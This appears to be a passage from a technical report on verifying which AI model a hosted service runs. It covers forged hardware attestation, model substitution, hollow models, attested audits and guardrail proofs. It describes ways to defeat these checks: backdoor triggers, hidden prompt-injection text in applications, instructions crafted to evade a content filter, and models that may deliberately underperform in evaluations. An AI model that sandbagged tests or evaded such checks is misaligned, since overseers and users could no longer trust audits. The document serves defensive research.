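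The clinic's case is much closer to BuilderNet's than to the bank's, because the party it suspects may own the servers. If the vendor's guarantee holds only when the operator keeps attackers away from the hardware, it depends on the honesty that the clinic is trying to verify. The exclusion is defensible as a description of the product, but a self-hosted server's report should not count as proof when the server's owner is the suspect.

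The report still has some value. Without attestation, an operator can swap models by changing a setting, and can later blame a mistake or an overloaded server. To defeat the attestation that TEE.fail targets, the operator has to attach a board to a server, extract a key and build software that sends customers false reports. Several employees might know, and none could call it an accident. But the equipment costs far less than a data-centre GPU, and one key could cover every server the operator runs, so the clinic shouldn't rely on the expense to deter the operator.

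What counts as in scope is also less fixed than the statements suggest. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack on its security processor that needs physical access. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but released firmware fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. When a threat model excludes physical attacks, the vendor has not promised the clinic protection against them, but it may still release a fix where one is possible.

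### Which attacker each defence stops

The replies to the critics mostly change who has access to the machine or which machines a verifier accepts.

| Defence | Attacker it stops | Attacker it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral cloud company hosts the enclave | An operator who rents virtual machines and cannot reach the servers | The cloud company, a dishonest employee there, or an operator working with either |
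| The verifier accepts only listed machines or sites | Someone with a key from any other machine | Someone who can reach a listed machine, or copied its key earlier |
| The manufacturer revokes leaked keys | Someone using a key that the manufacturer knows about | Someone whose theft nobody has noticed |
| The verifier requires fixed firmware | An operator using a published flaw that the fix removes | An operator with an interposer or an unpublished flaw |
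| The verifier requires evidence from several manufacturers | Someone who can break only one manufacturer's design | An operator with physical access to all the machines |

Neutral hosting probably helps the clinic most. An operator who rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company controls neither the building nor the hypervisor, so it can't carry out the physical attacks or the software-only ones. It would need help from the cloud company, which gains little from the substitution and has a large business to lose. This protection may not hold if the operator rents a whole physical server and installs its own hypervisor, since it may then have all the access that Staleus requires.

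The clinic also has to know that the enclave is in the cloud company's building. An operator with an extracted Intel key can run an ordinary server in its own office and sign a report that looks as if it came from a rented machine. The hosting company therefore has to provide proof of the location that the operator can't forge. Chuang and colleagues say that enclave-based services began moving to such checks after they disclosed TEE.fail. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves have an advantage here when the operator rents from Amazon, because Amazon's hypervisor signs the evidence.

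A list of approved processors is stricter than a check on location. Each listed machine has to be in a secure place, and other processors receive no secrets even if their reports are valid. The list would stop an operator that had extracted a key from a spare server in its laboratory, but not one that had extracted the key from a listed server before delivering that server to the secure site, because the key would remain valid after the move. Someone would have to vouch for the machine's whole history, not only its present location. DDRop also makes later inspections less reassuring, since the attacker needs the machine only briefly.

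Revocation works best when the victim reports the theft, but here the thief may be the machine's owner. The processor also keeps working normally after its key is copied. The manufacturer is likely to learn of the leak only if the thief publishes the key or makes a visible mistake, such as signing reports for far too many servers to be one machine. Updating the firmware doesn't prevent the theft either, because the TEE.fail attack worked on machines with Intel's current updates.

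Requiring several manufacturers' signatures may add less protection than it appears to. Servers with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU already supply two reports, but in the dstack attack the GPU's report came from another computer and gave no independent evidence of which program was sending work to that GPU. Two roots of trust give the clinic extra protection only if each separately supports the same fact, for example if an Intel server and an AMD server both confirm the hash of a build.

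Even then, the failures may not be independent. If each manufacturer's evidence had a 2% chance of being false, for unrelated reasons, both would be false only 0.04% of the time. But DDRop works against both Intel and AMD, so an operator that owned both servers could attack them with the same kind of board. For the clinic to get most of the benefit, different companies would have to control the two machines, with neither able to access the other's hardware.

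## Other ways to check which model answered

An operator that can forge hardware reports can pass every check described so far, because those checks all depend on a signing key inside a processor. The clinic can get evidence that doesn't depend on that key by studying the answers themselves, having someone rerun a sample of requests on a trusted copy of the model, or asking for a mathematical proof that an answer follows from a particular set of weights.

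### Testing the answers

A behavioural test compares a service's answers with those of a known copy of the model. This is difficult because even honest hosts choose different temperatures, penalise repeated words or add a default system prompt, usually without saying so. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that allows for these choices. The auditor needs only the text of the answers and a local copy of the model.

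The local copy reads each answer and assigns every token a surprisal, −log q, where q is the probability the model gave that token. The model's probabilities also determine the expected surprisal at that point, H, and its variance, σ². The answer's score is:

z = Σ(surprisal − H) ÷ √(Σσ²)

Suppose an answer has 30 words, and for each one the model gives "daily" a probability of 0.7 and "weekly" 0.3. The model would write "weekly" about nine times. An answer that contains it 20 times has a score of 4.4. The model would almost never produce an answer with a score that high.

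The auditor then finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero. This removes most of the effect of settings that shift every answer together. Answers that still score above 3 count as suspicious. To set a limit on suspicious answers, the auditor runs the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations and finds, for each one, the count that 95% of honest audits stay within. The highest of these counts is the limit.

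Mei and colleagues built simulated audits from 143,955 real answers collected through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary honest services. When a substitute model supplied 10% of the answers, an audit of 200 requests detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

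When the substitute was the advertised model's previous release, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even if it supplied a quarter of the answers. When the same release ran on another host, the test caught a 10% substitution in 69% of audits.

The clinic's 35 GB copy would probably pass too. Mei and colleagues count eight-bit and four-bit weights as honest configurations, so their limit allows for rounding. On answers of up to 30 tokens, the test flagged services with four-bit weights in at most 1.3% of audits. On longer answers, the rate reached 52.5% for one service, but that service also added its own system prompt and ignored the requested temperature.

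*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, which had some success at detecting four-bit rounding, gives a formula for the number of requests an auditor needs. Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, q the chance that a substituted answer is recognizable as one, and δ the acceptable risk of seeing no recognizable substitute. The auditor needs about ln(1/δ) ÷ (εq) requests. With invented values of 10% for ε, 20% for q and 5% for δ, that is 150 requests. If the operator halves ε, the number doubles. A real audit needs more requests because some answers from the advertised model also look suspicious.

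Cai and colleagues warn that an operator might also detect benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Mei and colleagues make the test harder to detect by using ordinary conversations, code and mathematics as prompts, and the clinic could send test requests that look like its usual ones.

### Rerunning a sample of requests

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can also rerun particular requests and compare the answers. This isn't simple, because the same model often gives different answers to the same request when it runs on GPUs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one prompt produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs through the same software, with random sampling switched off.

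The differences come from rounding. A processor keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A server's order of addition can depend on its software, its type of GPU, and how many other customers' requests it is handling. According to *EigenAI* (2026), GPU generations also round slightly differently, so exact repetition requires everyone to use the same GPU architecture.

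When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token then depends on that choice. The auditor therefore gives the trusted copy the prompt and the operator's answer together and checks each token against the text before it, rather than generating a new answer to compare. This also takes less GPU time, because a GPU can process existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

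Karvonen and colleagues add a random seed shared by the operator and the auditor. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each possible token's score and choosing the highest total. With the same seed, the auditor gets the same random numbers. Suppose the auditor's totals are 2.10 for "daily" and 2.09 for "weekly", but the operator's answer says "weekly". Rounding could explain that gap of 0.01, but a gap of 1.5 would be much harder to explain.

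In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Average gaps over 300 tokens distinguished four-bit weights from the original with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A patient summary may well be that long, so this method can provide some evidence about a single answer, which a batch test cannot.

The auditor sets the tolerance by running honest servers on trusted hardware and recording how much their results vary. An auditor that accepts several types of GPU must allow for more variation. For one model, differences between results from NVIDIA's A100 and H200 GPUs made it hard to detect a server using a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation, based on either the worst case under the floating-point standard or measured differences.

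An operator can cheat within these tolerances if the shortcut changes the results no more than rounding does. In a long text, for example, the server can ignore earlier words that carry very little weight at the current step. *FlashProve-Next* measured an upper limit on this saving for a four-billion-parameter model. When the checker saw only each step's output, the server could skip 12–15% of the computation at about 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% at 16,000 to 32,000. The clinic would be paying for work the operator did not do, though it might not mind because each change is as small as ordinary rounding.

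*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) may make some of these tolerances unnecessary. It shows how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their additions, and reproduces the GPUs' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor in every test. An auditor would still have to reproduce the model's other operations.

Other schemes have the operator send a short fingerprint of the model's internal values with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues' version detected four-bit weights from only two tokens. But they warn that an operator could produce the text by any method, then run the genuine model over it to get matching fingerprints. Fingerprints therefore show that the genuine model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it.

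Checking a random sample of answers can be enough to catch substitution. Suppose the operator substitutes 10% of the clinic's answers and the auditor reruns 44 requests chosen at random. If a rerun always exposes a substitute, the chance that the auditor catches none is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. The operator can't treat the sampled requests differently, because the auditor chooses them only after it has answered.

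The auditor needs the weights, the random seed and the full prompt, including any instructions the operator added, so it also sees the patient's record. The clinic could avoid exposing real records by sending invented ones at a temperature of zero, which also removes the need for a seed. This works only if the operator can't tell the invented records from real ones. Karvonen and colleagues tried requests at that temperature on commercial hosts of an open-weight model.

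### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an answer follows from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. The operator publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights as a hash does. For each answer, it produces a proof that weights matching the commitment give this output for this input. The clinic can check the proof without trusting a chip maker or an auditor.

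The operator writes each step of the calculation as an equation and combines the equations into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the checker picks a random point from a large enough set, a false equation will almost certainly fail there. Checking this way takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

Because these equations have to be exact, most systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses whole numbers that wrap around to zero at 2,130,706,433. An operator could try to hide an error of exactly that size, so the system also proves that no calculation is large enough to wrap around.

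On one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU, Solberg's system proved a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. If time and cost grew in proportion to the model's size, a proof for the clinic's 70-billion-parameter model would take about 200 seconds and cost about 14 cents. The proof is about 135 MB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

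Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would expose a private model. That doesn't matter for the clinic's open-weight model, but a loss of accuracy might. The whole-number version chose the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The clinic would have to test the whole-number version of its model separately, as it would a rounded copy.

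FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the weights. According to Solberg, a competitor, it can generate proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion for each token. One H100 GPU handles about 111 tokens a second, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token text, when it processes 24 texts at a time. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text, and the system doesn't check random sampling.

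Older figures are much worse, but they are out of date. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. The estimate came from zkLLM, a 2024 system that proved one pass of the model in 803 seconds. Speed still depends heavily on the system and the hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another system, DeepProve, took 104 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with only 16 tokens.

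Some designs need less computation because they prove only a random sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM at 388 seconds for a seven-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few for checking, but this also reveals the weights involved.

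*FlashProve-Next*, by an independent researcher, hides the weights and lets the operator keep its normal floating-point software. With its default settings, though, an operator could get just under half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and takes about 6.6 times as much work.

### A valid proof about a hollow model

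Suppose the clinic switches to a private model that the operator advertises as having 70 billion parameters. The operator publishes the model's layout and a commitment to its weights, and every answer comes with a valid proof. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that most of the advertised model could still have no effect on the answers.

Their simpler method adds empty layers. Each layer in a language model typically takes a list of numbers x, calculates an adjustment F(x), and passes on x + F(x). If all the weights in an added layer are zero, F(x) = 0 and the layer passes on x unchanged. The proof covers the added layer like any other, but the operator can skip that layer when serving customers.

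The other method makes the model wider by copying its numbers. If the small model works with (1, 3), the large one works with (1, 3, 1, 3). Models repeatedly rescale such lists by their mean and standard deviation. Both lists have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so the copies stay identical. The added weights process each copy separately, and the last step combines them into the small model's answer.

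Gong and colleagues took a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 and declared that it had 12 layers and a width of 1,024. The proofs passed and the answers did not change. A genuine model of the declared size took 3.1 times as long as the falsely declared one to generate each token, but its proofs were the same size and took almost the same time to make. The experiment used small models and 64-token prompts, but the algebra does not depend on size.

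The proofs correctly show that the answers follow from the committed weights, but they don't show how much computation was necessary. Gong and colleagues exclude models with public weights from the attack, so the clinic's original open-weight model is safe from it. The clinic can compute the commitment from the files it tested.

The paper's reviewers doubted that operators have much reason to do this, because many customers judge a model by its answers, not its size. A clinic that had tested the hollow model, for example, would still be getting the model it tested. The attack matters more to customers who pay by model size and to regulators whose rules depend on size.

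The same doubt applies to an attested hash of private weights. A file made mostly of zeros also has a valid hash, so a matching hash doesn't show how much of the model affects its output.

Attesting the serving software as well can stop the operator from avoiding computation, if the measured program calculates every layer in full, including the empty ones. Someone has to read the code, though, because the operator may have written it to skip those layers. Gong and colleagues consider requiring a proof that the weights are not all zero, but point out that an attacker could design other weights that pass this check and still reduce the computation. A trusted party with access to the weights could look for empty or copied layers directly.

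### Marked layers on a device

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines a behavioural test with an enclave. It is meant for companies that sell phones and similar devices with a language model installed, which a reseller might replace with another model. The device's enclave normally has only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory, far too little to run the model inside it.

Before selling the device, the company slightly adjusts the weights in each layer so that certain secret inputs produce a secret pattern in the layer's output. The model runs outside the enclave. Every 50 to 500 tokens, depending on the company's settings, the enclave picks several layers at random, copies them into protected memory and runs the secret inputs through them. If any pattern is wrong, the enclave resets the device.

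If an attacker has altered t of L layers and the enclave checks k of them in each of r rounds, the attacker's chance of escaping is:

P = [C(L − t, k) ÷ C(L, k)]ʳ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 32 layers and four checked each round, an attacker who altered four layers would go undetected through ten rounds about 0.4% of the time. One who altered a single layer would go undetected 26% of the time, and one who replaced the whole model would be caught in the first round. These figures assume that an altered layer always loses its pattern. A pattern that survives small changes would be weaker evidence than a hash.

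Zhang and colleagues tested models of 1 to 15 billion parameters and recovered every pattern from the genuine ones. Their method added 62 times less delay than the best earlier system. However, the enclave checks a copy of each layer and relies on the device's operating system and hypervisor to ensure that the copy matches the running model. The operator of the clinic's server controls both, so it could present the marked layers for checking and use different layers to answer.

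### Which methods fail separately

| Method | What the clinic trusts | What it learns | Cost per answer | Private models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the hosting site and the measured software | Which software and weights produced the answer | Small: 1.0–7.5% less text per second in NVIDIA's test | Yes, by hash |
| Behavioural test | The auditor's copy and its choice of honest configurations | Whether a batch of answers looks unlike the model's | Under 0.1 cents per test request, plus up to 2.4 GPU-seconds | No, the auditor needs the weights |
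| Recomputation | The auditor's copy, machine and tolerance | Whether an answer matches the model's within that tolerance | One pass over the text for each answer checked | Only if the auditor has the weights |
| Exact proof without secrecy | The mathematics and the checking program | That a whole-number version of the model gives this answer | 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens with 32 billion parameters | No, repeated proofs leak the weights |
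| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking program | That committed weights give this output | About nine GPU-seconds for 1,024 tokens in FlashProve, which checks one token by default | Yes, but the model may be hollow |
| Marked layers on a device | The enclave, operating system and hypervisor | That the sampled layers carry the seller's pattern | Depends on how often the enclave checks | Yes, for the seller |

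For an open-weight model, the clinic's best combination is probably attestation with recomputation by an outside auditor. An operator with a stolen signing key can forge the hardware report, but the forgery doesn't help its 35 GB copy match release R when the auditor reruns the request. To hide a shortcut inside the auditor's tolerance, an operator would have to change the serving software or its settings, which a genuine report can reveal if it measures both. Inference receipts can establish which answers the auditor should rerun.

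These two methods fail independently only if the auditor uses its own machine and checks its own copy of the weights. If the auditor runs that copy in an enclave on the operator's server, a single hardware attack could defeat both. An exact proof could replace the auditor, but the operator would then have to serve the whole-number version of the model.

Behavioural tests and recomputation both rely on a reference copy of the model, so both can give the wrong result if the auditor has downloaded the wrong release. The clinic may still want both, because a behavioural test doesn't need the seed, the hidden prompt or the operator's help.

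For a private model, a zero-knowledge proof protects the clinic against a forged hardware report, because a stolen signing key doesn't help anyone produce a false proof. But a hollow model would pass both the proof and the attested hash check, so using them together doesn't help the clinic verify the model's size.

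## What a verified identity says about behaviour

Suppose all six premises hold, so the clinic knows that release R computed its summary under conditions C. The clinic wanted to know this because it hopes to rely on tests of R. Its reasoning continues:

1. The model behind this service is release R.
2. An evaluator found R acceptable.
3. So this service is acceptable.

The evidence described so far supports only the first line. The second depends on what the evaluator tested and who chose the tests. Even if both are true, the conclusion follows only if the service uses R in much the same way as the evaluator did, because the service's system prompt, settings and any tools or filters also affect its behaviour.

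### A backdoor and an unknown model

Suppose someone with access to R's training adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If a record mentions one brand of painkiller, the model leaves out any warning about kidney disease. The developer signs the files without knowing about the backdoor. The enclave loads exactly those files, every receipt contains the right hash, and all the checks pass because the backdoor is part of R.

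Tests could easily miss a backdoor in a verified model. If one record in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test with 500 records has about a 0.5% chance of including it, and an attacker can choose a rarer trigger. The verified identity becomes useful after someone finds the backdoor. The developer can announce the hash of the affected release, and a clinic that used the model can match that hash against its receipts to find the summaries that need checking.

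Suppose a clinic uses a private model whose developer publishes only a hash of the weights. A match shows that the same weights are still running, so the clinic's own earlier tests remain relevant. But outsiders can't examine the weights, and the hash is no evidence for or against a claim by the developer that the model resists malicious instructions.

### Certifying a property instead of a hash

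*Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) argued that someone checking a remote computer usually cares about its properties, such as whether it keeps programs separate from one another, rather than its exact configuration. Imamura similarly calls a program's digest "just an identifier, not a semantic guarantee".

Sadeghi and Stüble objected to hashes mostly on commercial and practical grounds. A company that accepted only a few familiar configurations could shut out people who used Linux. Security updates changed the hash, and there were too many software combinations for anyone to assess them all. In *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (2006), Chen, Landfermann and colleagues add that a computer with the expected hash may still lack the desired security properties, which is the objection that matters most to the clinic.

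Property-based attestation replaces the hash with a statement about a property. In one of Sadeghi and Stüble's versions, it works as follows:

1. A certifier examines a configuration S and signs a certificate that S provides property P.
2. A security chip in the computer measures the configuration that is running.
3. The chip checks that the certificate names this configuration and the property the remote party asked about.
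4. The chip signs a statement that the computer has property P, together with the remote party's nonce.

The remote party learns that the computer has the property without learning which software it runs. After an update, the certifier can issue a certificate for the new version, so the remote party doesn't need a new reference value.

The difficult part is deciding whether S provides P. Sadeghi and Stüble do not specify how to evaluate this, and they assume that both sides fully trust the certifier. Chen and colleagues keep the certifier in their 2006 protocol, and note that such organisations are usually liable only for intentional misbehaviour, not for weaknesses they failed to detect. A certifier that honestly missed the backdoor in R would therefore probably not be liable to the clinic.

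Chen, Löhr and colleagues (2008), in *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party*, remove the certifier from the protocol. The two sides agree on a list of acceptable configurations, and the computer proves that its own is on the list without revealing which one it is. The chip hides the configuration number c with a random number r by computing

C = gᶜ × hʳ mod p

and signs C. For each number cⱼ on the list, both sides divide C by g raised to the power cⱼ. When cⱼ equals c, the factors of g cancel and leave hʳ, whose exponent the computer knows. It then uses a ring signature, which proves that the signer knows the secret behind one of several values but not which one.

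In a small example, p is 23, g is 2, h is 3, c is 7 and r is 5. Both 2⁷ and 3⁵ equal 13 mod 23, so C is 13 × 13 mod 23, which is 8. Dividing C by 2⁷ gives 13, which is 3⁵, and the computer has the exponent 5. With numbers of a realistic size, a computer whose configuration was not on the list would not have the exponent for any of the results.

The two sides still have to decide which configurations belong on the list. Chen, Löhr and colleagues accept that some users can't judge this and will have to rely on someone else. The clinic would likewise have to rely on someone else to judge which model hashes belong on a list.

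### Running the test inside an enclave

Nobody can currently read 70 billion weights and certify that a model never omits an allergy. A test score is easier to certify because an enclave can run the test and sign the result. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's accuracy, fairness and other properties.

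Readers of an ordinary model card have to trust the developer's figures. A developer can instead send the model to a certifier such as Hugging Face, which computes a score and signs it, but this limits the developer to the scores the certifier offers and doesn't work for data the developer can't disclose. An enclave can compute the score while keeping the model and data secret. Duddu and colleagues still rely on outside certifiers for facts that no calculation can establish, such as where a dataset came from.

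*Attestable Audits* describes a full protocol for language models, from the test to the answers that users receive:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the developer can have an enclave produce a rounded copy and sign a statement that links the two hashes.
3. A fresh enclave publishes an encryption key with an attestation report. The developer checks the report and sends the encrypted model, and the auditor does the same with the test.
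4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes one overall result, with a report that links it to the hashes of the model and the test. The report goes into a transparency log.
5. A serving enclave includes the audit's report in its own evidence, loads the model, and stops if the hash is wrong.
6. With each answer, the user receives a signed record that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

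The developer never sees the test data, and the auditor never sees the weights. According to the published design's description, the audit report covers the result, but the signature in its pseudocode covers only the hashes of the model and the test. This needs correcting, because if a programmer followed the pseudocode exactly, an operator could put a better score next to a genuine report.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rounded to four bits, in an AWS Nitro Enclave with four processor cores and no GPU. It was tested on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum (summarization), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic answers). For comparison, the researchers ran the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU.

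| | Four-bit model in the enclave | 16-bit model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.84 tokens per second | 202 tokens per second |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Copying the model into the enclave took up to two minutes. The published results include speeds but no total running time. At those speeds, writing 500 summaries of the median length, 38 tokens, would take just under three hours.

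By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. *Attestable Audits* puts the enclave's overhead over GPU inference at 21.7 times, which matches the cost of its test on four ordinary processor cores without an enclave. Those cores produced 2.04 tokens a second, only slightly more than the enclave, so most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU. The researchers expected a GPU that supports enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as five times. NVIDIA's more recent figures show protected GPUs losing at most 7.5% of their speed, which suggests that the overhead could now be much lower.

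The protocol also lets a developer audit the rounded copy and serve the original, on the assumption that the rounded copy is a good approximation. The prototype's two versions scored 7.5 percentage points apart on MMLU, although a difference in context size may explain part of the gap. The clinic should therefore require an audit of the same files that the server loads.

### From source code or weights to a verdict

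Imamura's *Attestable Audit*, a separate proposal despite the similar title, addresses secret software from a developer who may be dishonest. For a program, the verifier joins three pieces of evidence:

- An attested build report links the hash of the source code and the hash of the build settings to the measurement of the finished program.
- An audit report from another enclave links the same two hashes to the tests that the enclave ran and their verdicts.
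- The running server's attestation report contains the measurement of the program now in use.

The verifier checks that both hashes match across the build and audit reports, and that the running program's measurement matches the one in the build report. It can then conclude, without seeing the source code, that the program was built from code that received the verdicts in the audit report.

Model weights need no build report because the audit report links the hash of the weight file directly to a score. The score might measure resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a document. If the measured server reports the same hash for its weights, the score applies to the weights it loaded.

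So far this is only a sketch for language models. Imamura's prototype audited Python code. It checked a script's syntax and ran Bandit, a security scanner for Python code, inside an Intel SGX enclave. The prototype showed that an enclave can produce the audit certificate, but did not test the rest of the chain.

This design replaces the certifier of 2004 with a program that anyone can inspect. An ordinary certificate shows that the certifier signed it, while an audit report also shows which test ran. The clinic still has to decide how much to rely on the verdict. Imamura compares a proof checker, which can establish a theorem under stated assumptions, with fuzzing, which runs a program on many unusual inputs and can show only that none of them caused a failure. A language model's benchmark score is closer to a fuzzing result.

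A developer that hosted the audit enclave itself could forge a verdict with a physical attack, so Imamura recommends a neutral host.

### From the tested model to the served one

Suppose a public institute tests release R by having it summarise 1,000 invented patient records, and finds that three summaries omit an allergy. The institute publishes the result with the release's root hash, 5e1b…a904. A hospital later offers a service that it says uses R, and patients want to know whether the institute's result applies to the service.

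| Link | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The institute tested R's files | The institute's signature or an attested audit | It may have tested a rounded copy |
| The test found three omissions | An audit report that covers the result | The test may count omissions badly |
| The hospital's server loaded the same files | The evidence for the clinic's first three premises, reference values and genuine hardware | The operator may have forged the hardware report |
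| A given summary came from that server | An inference receipt | Other summaries may have no receipt |
| The server used R as the institute did | Measured prompts and settings, where the design includes them | The hospital may have added tools or longer records |
| Three omissions in 1,000 are acceptable | None from attestation | People may disagree about the limit |

Attestation can show patients that the hospital's answer came from the same files the institute tested. Without it, they would have to trust the product's name. This works only if the institute knows which files it tested. If it tested R through the developer's online service and kept no receipts, it wouldn't know, and patients could learn little from the hospital's matching hash.

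### Publishing only favourable audits

A developer could run many audits and publish only the good ones. Suppose a poor model has a 10% chance of passing a test because its answers vary at random. If the developer tries 20 times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The report of that pass would be genuine. Imamura therefore warns that a verdict shows only that this audit produced these results, and that other audits may have failed.

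Imamura replies that the people who rely on audits should specify the required tests in advance, so that the developer can't replace a difficult test with an easy one. The developer could still repeat a required test until the model passed, unless the rules also fix the random seed, as the *Attestable Audits* prototype did. Even with a fixed seed, the developer could change the weights slightly and try again, if it was willing to serve the changed version.

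A public log of every audit, including failed ones, would cover only audits run through the official system. The developer can run the same test privately first and submit only a model it expects to pass. This does little harm if the test measures something useful and the model has really improved, but more if the developer has trained the model on the test questions.

Keeping the test questions secret makes that kind of training harder, but the two enclave designs differ in what they keep secret. *Attestable Audits* hides the test data to prevent cheating, while Imamura makes the audit's configuration public so that users can judge the verdict. In the example, the institute could keep its 1,000 records secret, publish the rules for counting omissions, and let a regulator inspect the records. Patients would then have to trust the regulator's judgement of the questions, but they would not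 have to trust the developer's report of the score.

### What a benchmark can miss

Even an honest test covers only a small part of a model's behaviour. If a test finds three omissions in 1,000 records, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.06% to 0.9%. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year might see between 6 and 90 omissions. This estimate also assumes the invented records resemble the hospital's real ones. If the real records are longer or contain more abbreviations, the rate could be higher than in the test.

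Random sampling is also poor protection against an attacker, who can choose a trigger that no test includes. *Attestable Audits* raises the possibility that some models deliberately perform badly during evaluations. A model that can detect a test may behave differently in the hospital even though its weights are identical. A good score also doesn't establish a private model's size, since a hollow model could earn the same score as the smaller model inside it.

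Attestation can make a benchmark's failures easier to prove, though it can't make a weak benchmark stronger. In *Attestable Audits*, the signed record of an answer includes the audit result, and a user can show it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. If a summary omitted an allergy, the hospital couldn't easily blame an unapproved model. The institute could add similar cases to its next test and tell everyone who uses a model with the same hash about the problem.

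### The same weights in a different service

Suppose the hospital adds a system prompt that limits every summary to 100 words. The weights still match, but the model may now leave out allergies that it mentioned in the institute's test. For test results to apply to the new setup, the institute would have to test R with that prompt, and the hospital would have to include the prompt in the attested configuration.

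Bicakci's design for grant evaluation takes the first of these steps. A public funding agency uses a language model to help score applications. It keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write proposals to suit the model, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the rules it had approved. Before evaluation begins, the agency signs a manifest listing the hashes of the model, scoring rules, prompt template and serving software, and records it in a transparency log.

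A program then checks each application for hidden instructions, such as a command in white text to assign the maximum score. It removes the hidden text and records anything suspicious. The enclave receives the cleaned application, combines it with the prompt and the rules, and runs the model. The enclave then signs a record containing the scores, a timestamp, the attestation report and hashes of the original application, the cleaned version, the full input and the output.

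An appeal board can use this record to check that the agency evaluated the right file with the approved prompt and rules, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. The cleaning happens outside the enclave, so the board also has to check that it removed nothing important. A human panel makes the final funding decision. Bicakci has published the design but no prototype.

Applicants learn that the agency used the rules it committed to, but not whether those rules are fair. Bicakci also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the manifest itself, and would prefer an independent body to hold it.

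The hospital could commit to its system prompt in the same way, but every change would then require another test. Three prompts, two sets of tools and two safety filters already make 12 versions of the service. Sadeghi and Stüble described this problem of too many configurations in 2004. The institute could test a few typical versions and limit what the hospital may change, but it would then be judging the untested versions by their similarity to the tested ones.

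Tools are harder to cover because an outside drug database may return different information tomorrow. The institute could test how the model handles missing or wrong entries, which would give the hospital some idea of the risk.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer for safeguards. An AI agent is a system that can use tools and take several steps to complete a task. In the paper's design, an open-source program runs in an enclave and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through a guardrail, a filter for unsafe or false content. The enclave signs a report that links this program to the user's request and the response. The developer loads the agent after the measurement, so its instructions stay private.

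In tests on an AWS Nitro Enclave, the guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run than on an ordinary server. Producing each report added about a tenth of a second. Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code, the report and the response in separate trials, and verification detected every change.

An agent can still give unsafe answers when a guardrail is running. The content filter in the experiment detected only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer could also study the open-source filter and write agent instructions that get around it. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the filter altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest that whatever the developer loads later be limited to text instructions.

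The measured program also relied on outside services to run both language models, GPT-5.1 and the content filter Llama Guard 3, so neither model was inside the enclave. The report could show that the program had called the filter, but users still had to trust the outside service to run the right filter model. A hospital using this arrangement would need separate evidence of which models had run.
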